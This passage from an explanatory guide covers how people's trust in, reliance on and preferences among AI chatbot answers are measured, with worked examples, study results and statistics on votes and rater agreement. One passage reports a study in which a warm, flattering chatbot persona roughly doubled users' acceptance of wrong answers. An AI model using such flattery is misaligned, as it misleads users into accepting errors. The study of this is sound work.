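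Before participants learned the truth, the type of indicator had a statistically detectable but tiny effect on trust (partial eta squared = 0.003). It explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. These results may be consistent, because a useful warning may well lower trust.

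Correct answers raised people's trust in the chatbot only slightly at this stage too, with a Cohen's d of 0.084. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw a correct answer would report more trust than a random person who saw an incorrect one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if correctness had no effect.

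Ratings of accuracy were more worrying, because presenting an answer with high confidence raised its rating about as much as being right did. Among people who saw some kind of confidence indicator, right answers scored 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.62. High-confidence answers also scored 3.77, and low-confidence answers 3.62.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the effect of correctness grew to a Cohen's d of 1.935. By the same bell-curve estimate, a person who saw a right answer would now report more trust than a person who saw a wrong one about 91% of the time. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Trust also fell slightly further after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence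 ones.

Indicators may still be useful. Once people know whether an answer is right, a label estimating its chance of being right adds little. The researchers also reminded participants of the result just before the final ratings, which probably increased its influence. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people saw only one static screenshot, couldn't click on the sources and had no decision to make. An indicator that proved accurate over weeks of use might have a bigger effect.

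Topic affected initial trust more than the indicators did, but its effect was still small. People trusted medical answers least, whether or not the answers were correct. Such caution is sensible, but it doesn't help people recognize an incorrect answer, such as one that gives the wrong dose.

### Citations that nobody opened

Screenshots can't show whether people would open a source. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the Edge browser. Participants looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, explaining their thoughts as they went.

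The presence of citations was usually enough to ease people's worries about made-up answers. One participant said they wouldn't open a cited page if the answer already gave them what they needed. People knew in principle that they should check important facts, but many planned to use a search engine, which was also where they thought Copilot got its information.

One participant who did look at a citation had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The link seemed reliable to them because it had a ".org.uk" address and appeared to be connected to the National Health Service. The page was actually about a training course, named after sage and thyme, on how to talk to people in distress. The participant was confused but still thought the health claims were correct because they sounded logical.

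The study had no comparison group that saw answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations added to trust. The participants were also mostly young women recruited through one university, where people may be used to assuming citations are sound. Still, the study shows why evaluators should record whether people opened a source, as well as ask whether the source made them trust the answer.

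### Medical answers of high and low accuracy

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested more directly whether lay people's ratings follow accuracy. (*NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) The researchers had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy based on the physicians' verdicts.

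In the main rating experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each saw ten questions with answers. Some answers came from GPT-3 and some from doctors on the health service, but participants didn't know which were which.

| Source of answer | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Share judged valid | Tendency to follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
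| Doctors | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers at least as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and the differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. The comparison with doctors needs some care because doctors on the service often wrote hurried, garbled replies, which participants found harder to understand. Six other physicians who rated the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy overall.

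The more useful comparison is between the two groups of AI answers, whose trustworthiness ratings differed by only 0.20 points on a five-point scale even though physicians had judged one group much less accurate. "Low accuracy" did not always mean false, since an answer could be put in that group if most physicians said "maybe". Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might be more careful. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones any easier for lay people to spot.

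### Rating right and wrong answers separately

Shekar and colleagues could see this problem because they knew which answers were accurate before they asked anyone to rate them. Any evaluator can do the same:

1. Check the answers first, using the methods in the previous section.
2. Show each user a mixture of right and wrong answers without saying which are which.
3. Ask for a trust rating after every answer.
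4. Average the ratings for right answers and wrong answers separately, and report both averages along with the difference.

It helps to have each person rate both right and wrong answers, because some people give high ratings to everything. It's better to find the difference between each person's average ratings for right and wrong answers, then average those differences across people. The evaluator should average the ratings for abstentions separately. Assistant A has only 20 wrong answers, so the evaluator should include most of them, or their average rating will be very uncertain. The sample should also include a similar number of right answers.

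Reporting only the difference between average trust ratings for right and wrong answers would hide how much users trust the system overall. A system rated 6.5 for right answers and 6.0 for wrong ones has the same gap as one rated 3.0 and 2.5, but users of the first are likely to believe its mistakes, while users of the second are likely to dismiss its correct answers.

Suppose Assistant B's mean of 5.6 came from ratings of all 200 answers, of which 75% were right. Users might have given both right and wrong answers an average of 5.6, and then their trust would not help them avoid B's 50 mistakes. Or they might have given right answers an average of 6.1 and wrong ones 4.1, which would also produce a mean of 5.6 but would mean that they often noticed when B was wrong. Assistant A's mean of 5.1 is ambiguous in the same way. The half-point gap shows that users trust B more, but only by checking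 the answers can we tell that B gives more false ones.

An evaluator also cannot say that 5.6 out of 7 is too much trust for a system with 75% accuracy, because the two numbers are on different scales. To allow a comparison, the evaluator can also ask users, "Out of 100 answers from this assistant, how many do you think are correct?" This question measures perceived accuracy rather than trust, but the evaluator can compare the user's estimate directly with B's 75%.

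## Observing when users act on an answer

To measure reliance, an evaluator has to watch people make decisions. Users gave Assistants A and B average trust ratings of 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7, but those ratings don't show whether anyone would act on a false answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how far they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior.

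### Answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment, a user answers a question alone, sees the system's answer, and then gives a final answer. The evaluator already knows which answers are right. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer this way. In a few, people saw the advice from the start, which is quicker but leaves the evaluator unable to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

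The experiment yields several measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all final answers |
| Switching | First answers that the user changed after seeing the advice ÷ all first answers |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown |
| Under-reliance rate | Right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown |

Some researchers calculate the switching rate only from the questions on which the user and the system initially disagreed. If a user disagrees with the system on 40 questions out of 100 and switches on 20, the switching rate is 50% by this method and 20% when all the questions are counted.

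For numerical answers, there is also the weight of advice, which shows how far a user moved towards the system:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer)

Suppose a user guesses that a bridge is 400 metres long, the system answers 600, and the user settles on 550. The weight of advice is 150/200, or 0.75. If the bridge is really 450 metres long, the user's error has doubled from 50 metres to 100. Weight of advice measures how much the system influenced the user, so it can be high even when the advice made the user's answer worse.

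### Why overall agreement hides errors

Users accepted 144 of Assistant A's 160 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. They accepted 144 of Assistant B's 150 right answers and 40 of its 50 wrong ones.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 154/180 = 86% | 184/200 = 92% |
| Right answers accepted | 144/160 = 90% | 144/150 = 96% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 10/20 = 50% | 40/50 = 80% |
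| Gap between right and wrong | 40 points | 16 points |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 16/160 = 10% | 6/150 = 4% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 10/154 = 6% | 40/184 = 22% |

B's developer could truthfully advertise that users accept 92% of its answers. That figure includes both correct and wrong answers, so it can be higher because users accept more of either. Users accept four times as many errors from B as from A, because B makes 2.5 times as many errors and users accept 1.6 times as large a share of them.

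B's one advantage is that users reject ten fewer of its right answers. Whether that makes up for the 30 more wrong answers they accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who rejects a right answer about a train time may only lose a minute looking it up, while someone who accepts a wrong one may miss the train.

A's over-reliance rate is based on only 20 wrong answers, so the margin of error is about 22 points either way. The table also leaves out A's 20 abstentions, since users had nothing to accept. An evaluator should still record what users did after an abstention, because a person who then guesses can end up as wrong as one who accepted a wrong answer.

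### Changes of mind

Acceptance counts have another weakness. If a user already believed something false and the system repeated it, the user's final answer would count as over-reliance even though the system had changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by counting only cases in which either the user or the system starts out right, but not both. They calculate two ratios:

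- **Relative AI reliance** is how often users adopt right advice after starting with a wrong answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often users keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

Suppose Maria and Tom each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right on 80 of them. Each user's first answers, given before seeing the system's, match the system's on 60 questions, of which 50 are right and ten are wrong. On the other 40, the system is right 30 times and the user ten times.

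| Measure | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switching, when they first disagreed | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 15/30 = 50% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 76% |

Maria and Tom have the same agreement and switching rates, but Tom is better at telling which advice to take. Maria switches half the time whether the advice is right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random. Both would have done better by copying the system every time.

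Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The advice came from a simple text classifier, not a chatbot. For half of the participants, the classifier highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

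Other kinds of explanation have improved one ratio and worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw which features influenced the system. They also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who got no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise.

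A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this kind of trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The score rose because people followed more of the right advice. They overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

Neither ratio counts users who switch from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer suggested by the system, as can happen on a question with four options. The system clearly influenced those decisions, so evaluators can report the ratios alongside over-reliance and under-reliance rates, but not instead of them. Evaluators can't calculate the ratios for Assistants A and B, because the acceptance counts don't include users' first answers.

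### What readers infer from an explanation

To reject wrong answers, users need some sign of which ones are doubtful. Researchers can often get a useful estimate of a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of the chance that those answers were right. Participants made each estimate after reading a question and a model's answer with its explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

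The researchers used AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information that could have helped them was missing from the text or went unnoticed. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

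In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers worded with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when shown only the answer and the model's confidence.

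Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because readers who doubted the model's answer often didn't know a better one.

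### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether supporting material changes what people do with a model's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation (supporting details, not an account of how the model works), links to sources, both or neither.

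| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When answers came without any supporting material, people in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This doesn't mean people usually prefer false answers. The study used questions chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got them right, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

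Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also narrowed the gap from −11.0 to −4.6 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap would think they helped and miss that people accepted more errors. Sources did better because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so the questions might have differed in other ways that affected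 agreement.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, which may be why they helped. In the study of Copilot users described earlier, the mere presence of citations reassured people. Kim and colleagues' participants also rarely opened the sources: 189 of 308 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so opening them might not explain the whole difference.

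### Who checks, and who agrees

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. Visiting more ordinary websites had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. A page visit shows that a user looked for evidence, but not whether the evidence was good or the user understood it.

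Participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but only about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all questions, these associations cancelled out, and trust had no detectable relationship with accuracy. The researchers measured trust after the task, so they can't establish that it caused either result. They also didn't collect participants' first answers, so some apparent agreement with the chatbot may have been coincidence.

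Half of the participants had a warm chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of people with a neutral chatbot. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more inclined to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

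The same team didn't find such an effect in a later experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts in either a warm or a neutral tone. For some participants, it also explained its points in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization.

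Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the four versions. The plain, neutral version lowered people's stated confidence in the experts the most, so tone and contextualization affected that confidence but had no measurable effect on decisions. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show over-reliance. It also had no group that reconsidered the decision without an assistant, and some people might have changed their minds anyway.

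A chatbot's manner might also influence whether people check its sources. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) varied the warmth and formality of a chatbot that answered health questions, and found signs that its persona affected how often people used the pages it cited. The study had only 57 participants, so its findings are better suited to guiding further research than product design.

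### Comparing people with the system alone

People can do much worse with a system than the system does when tested alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) showed this in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use any source they liked.

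On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group. Some people left important details out of their messages, and some didn't use a correct suggestion from the model. A test in which people only accepted or rejected a finished answer would not have revealed that they leave out details, because the system's answer depends partly on what the user writes.

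These models are also old. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions, but an evaluator can't assume that it does. The study also found that simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail.

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people using a model's answers did about as well as the model alone, but no better. Participants scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% alone, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Telling these participants to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their scores.

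Schemmer and colleagues set a higher standard, counting reliance as appropriate only if the person and system together outperform either one alone. The participants in their hotel-review study did not meet it. To test for this, an evaluator needs to score people alone, the system alone, and people using the system on the same questions.

### What changes outside the laboratory

As in the trust studies, participants had little at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, and *The Decision to Verify* offered 10 pence. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Most of the studies they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, who may not behave like a doctor or lawyer using a system at work.

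Asking participants for a first answer can also change their behaviour. Thinking before they see the advice might help them notice an error, but they might also be reluctant to abandon what they have just written. Many people consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Researchers can instead randomly assign some participants to answer without the system and others to use it from the start. This measures the system's average effect without requiring a first answer, but it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

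The systems in several experiments were wrong half the time, which gives researchers plenty of errors to study but can change which design looks best. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw sources alone and 51.5% when they also saw explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, those scores would have been 69.2% and 74.2%. Explanations would then have helped, because people would have had many more right answers to accept and far fewer wrong ones.

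People might not keep accepting answers at the same rate, however. Someone who has seen a chatbot get 50 questions right in a row may stop checking its answers, while someone who catches an early mistake may start checking them. Most sessions are too short to show these changes. Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time. An evaluator could follow the same users for several weeks, include a realistic number of errors, and compare how many of those errors users accept at the beginning and at the end.

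## Designing a human preference study

Suppose an evaluator shows people answers from Assistants A and B to the same 200 questions, without saying which assistant wrote which, and asks them to vote for the answers they prefer. B gets 60% of the votes (its win rate), although it gave 50 wrong answers and A gave only 20. People may have preferred B because its answers were longer and more polished, or because they missed its mistakes. The study's design determines whether the evaluator can tell which of these reasons explains the votes.

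### How voting works on Arena

The best-known preference study, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), is open to anyone. University researchers launched it in spring 2023. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

In an Arena "battle", a user types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The user can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Users can also pick two models by name, but Arena leaves those votes out of its public ranking. Developers may test several unreleased versions of a model on the site, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises.

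Little is known about the people who vote in Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The public voting records don't include age, occupation or area of expertise. They identify each voter only by a code derived from an internet address, so one code may cover a whole office and one person may have several codes.

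A few people also vote far more than the rest. In the records from May 2023 to August 2024, the most active 1% of voter codes cast 22% of the votes studied (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

Some votes in a preference study are junk. Chiang and colleagues tested a method for detecting suspicious voters, using 25 people who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the method flagged 14 people, including 13 of the 25 suspicious voters, and missed the other 12.

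### Whose prompts

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, and they keep supplying questions that no model has seen. But the evaluator has no answer key and no control over the topics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a popular chatbot test.

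The choice of prompts also affects how different two systems look. Chiang and colleagues compared an early version of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations.

With a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator can check every answer in advance and collect several votes on the same pair of answers. MT-bench, for example, uses 80 fixed questions. However, a fixed set reflects its designers' ideas about what matters, and once it is public, developers can train on it. A good compromise is to take a sample of real users' prompts, keep it fixed, and check the answers before anyone votes.

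### Which raters

Ordinary users have a real need for the answer, but those who choose to vote may differ from those who don't. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by recruiting paid crowdworkers to match a population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and United States at £9 an hour, with quotas for location, age, ethnicity and politics. But crowdworkers judge answers they didn't ask for, and they earn more per hour if they rush.

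Experts catch more errors, but they are expensive and may value things that ordinary users don't. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 randomly chosen battles without knowing the models' names. The students had to check facts with tools such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

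GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the original votes and in 87% to 89% of the students' verdicts. The students had different training from the voters and also had to check facts, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

### One answer or two

Raters can score answers one at a time, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently and their standards change. Raters who compare two answers don't need to agree on what a 4 means, and they can notice small differences. However, their votes don't show whether the preferred answer was any good.

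Chen and colleagues found a striking difference between the two kinds of judgement. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that had not changed. Over the whole period, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. (Its share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

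Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Better models probably raised people's expectations, although other influences that grew over the same months could also explain the change. An evaluator who collects ratings of single answers every year should therefore include some unchanged answers from earlier rounds, because a drop in those answers' scores would show that the raters had become harsher.

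### What to ask

A single question, such as "Which answer do you prefer?", is quick and lets people use their own priorities. But it doesn't separate those priorities, so a vote for answer B could mean that B seemed more accurate, was easier to read or had a nicer table.

Separate questions about correctness, clarity and trust can help, but the answers affect each other. A rater who has just voted for response B overall may call it more correct to be consistent. Asking about correctness first could prompt raters to look for errors they would otherwise have missed, and so change their overall vote. It is safest to ask different raters different questions. If that costs too much, the overall vote should come first, because it is the result most easily biased.

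It's also useful to ask raters how strong their preference is, because an ordinary vote counts weak and strong preferences the same. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song et al., 2023) describes an OpenAI dataset in which raters compared summaries using a nine-point slider. The preferred summary was only "possibly" better in 26% of the pairs and "definitely" better in 30%.

### Ties and bad answers

Without a tie option, people who see no difference between two answers have to choose at random or for a trivial reason. But offering a tie lets people avoid the effort of a close comparison. People may also pick a winner even when they can declare a tie. Jung and colleagues found that Arena users picked a winner in 79% of battles that consisted only of a greeting and in 56% of mathematics battles where both answers were correct. Some of these choices were probably arbitrary, but people can reasonably prefer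 one correct explanation to another.

A "both are bad" option lets people report that neither answer is acceptable, which a tie doesn't show. Rating methods often count it as a tie anyway, so two terrible answers have the same effect on a ranking as two excellent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest making people choose a winner and asking separately whether each answer is acceptable. This keeps the relative and absolute judgements apart, but it forces some arbitrary choices. Asking how strong each preference is would help to identify them.

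### Names, order and conversation length

Hiding the systems' names helps keep reputation from influencing the vote, but it makes the study less like real life, where people know which system they are using. It also doesn't always work. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an attacker can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer. Evaluators should at least remove answers in which a model names itself or its developer, as Arena does.

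Randomising which system's answer appears on the left takes almost no effort. If some raters favour the left-hand answer, each system should then benefit about equally. In Jung and colleagues' data, the left-hand answer won 35.8% of all votes and the right-hand one 36.7%, so position had little effect there. It could matter more on a phone, where the second answer may be off the screen.

Most preference votes cover a single exchange. Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns in Chiang and colleagues' early data. Single exchanges are cheap to collect and easy to compare, but they can't show whether a system remembers what the user said or gives in when challenged. In longer Arena conversations, both models receive the same follow-up message. A question prompted by one answer may make no sense as a reply to the other, and the conversations diverge. Talking to each model separately would be more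 natural, but the rater would then compare answers to different messages.

### Time and fact-checking

Raters who have 30 seconds will mostly judge how an answer reads. This may reflect casual use, but it favours answers whose errors take a minute to find. With more time, some raters will check the answers and others won't, so the result will depend on who took part.

Requiring everyone to check the answers before voting makes the votes reflect correctness more and everyday preference less. It also costs more. At £9 an hour, 780 votes cost £468 if each takes four minutes (52 hours in total), but about £59 if each takes 30 seconds (six and a half hours).

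Users who don't check answers can misjudge them, even when the question is objective. Jung and colleagues used two language models to grade Arena answers to mathematics problems and kept only the cases where both models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, users voted for the right one 74% of the time. They often made mistakes on questions involving taxes, discounts or square roots, where they would need a calculator to see the error.

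### Showing raters the errors

An evaluator can collect both quick votes and checked votes by randomly assigning raters to two groups that see the same pairs of answers. One group votes as usual. The other group first sees a short note under each answer that lists the answer's verified errors and gives the correct facts, or states that a check found no errors.

Here is what such a study might find for Assistants A and B.

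| Which answers were right | Questions | B's win rate, ordinary vote | B's win rate, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | 60% | 60% |
| Only A's | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| All other cases | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| All questions | 200 | 60% | 52% |

In the ordinary vote, B wins as often when it is wrong and A is right as when both are right. When voters see a note correcting the errors, B's win rate on the 30 questions where only A is right falls by 40 points to 20%, so many of its votes depended on people not knowing about the errors. The remaining votes came from people who read the note and preferred B anyway, or who ignored it.

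The win rate doesn't change on the 130 questions that both assistants got right. People seem to prefer B's way of answering, and the evaluator can report that preference without worrying that hidden mistakes caused it. If the win rate had changed here too, the notes would have been affecting votes in some other way, perhaps by making raters stricter overall.

Suppose instead that B had kept 60% of the votes on the 30 questions even with corrections. Raters might have spotted the errors already, or they might not have cared. The evaluator could find out which by asking another group, without showing them the corrections, which answer was more likely to be correct.

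Corrections also hint at what the evaluator thinks is important, so B's win rate may fall more than it would if people already knew the facts.

### From votes to ratings

With two systems, a win rate is enough. With 50, most pairs meet rarely, and a system that faces weak opponents will win more often. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each system a strength, s, and assuming that

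P(B beats A) = s_B / (s_A + s_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter. If A's strength is 1 and B's is 1.5, B should win 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the time.

Ranking sites usually convert strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess:

Rating = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

The gap between two systems is therefore 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stronger one's win rate. B's 60% win rate gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The constant shifts every rating equally, so a rating of 1,400 is meaningful only relative to the others.

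The model can also predict results for pairs of assistants that were never compared directly. If B beats a third assistant, C, 75% of the time, B's strength is three times C's. A's strength must then be twice C's, and A should beat C about 67% of the time. This prediction can be wrong if, for example, C is especially good at the kinds of question on which A is weak. Giving each assistant a single strength can't represent a group in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

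The basic formula does not account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena includes them by counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win plus one loss.

### How many votes

Small samples often produce a winner by luck. Suppose B's true win rate is 55% and the evaluator wants to distinguish it from 50%. Two conventions determine the number of votes. A two-sided 5% level means that two equally popular systems would appear different in only 5% of studies. Power of 80% means that the study would detect a real 55% win rate four times out of five. These conventions give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

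n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

| True win rate | Rating gap | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 points | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 points | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 points | about 190 |
| 75% | 191 points | about 30 |

These figures exclude ties. In Jung and colleagues' data, 27.5% of votes were ties or "both are bad", and at that rate an evaluator would need about 1,080 battles to get 780 votes with a winner.

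The corrections study needs more votes because it compares two groups. Detecting the overall fall in B's win rate from 60% to 52% would take about 600 independent votes in each group. On questions that only A got right, the fall is from 60% to 20%, so about 25 votes per group would be enough. It therefore makes sense to show raters extra questions of this kind, then weight each type of question by its original share when calculating the overall win rate.

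"Independent" is the difficult part. Ten votes from a person who loves bullet points mostly repeat one opinion. If each person casts m votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the effective number is roughly

Effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 78 people cast ten votes each and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, the 780 votes provide about as much information as 410 independent ones. To match 780 independent votes, the evaluator would need about 148 people casting ten votes each. The loss is greater when some people cast more votes than others, as in Arena.

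Votes on the same question or from the same week are also correlated. When Chen and colleagues accounted for shared weekly influences as well as the pair of models, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18, much like losing more than four-fifths of the votes. Treating every vote as independent would make the margin of error misleadingly narrow.

### When raters disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Some agreement happens by chance, especially if both usually pick the same system. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

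κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each prefer B on 60% of pairs and agree on 70%. By chance, they would both choose B on 36% of pairs and both choose A on 16%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if they choose one option much more often than the other. If both raters choose B 90% of the time and agree on 84% of pairs, kappa is only 0.11. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives about 0.80 for the same votes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used AC1 for this reason to measure agreement among five people who sorted questions by whether they needed a long answer. Evaluators should report the percentage agreement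 alongside either statistic.

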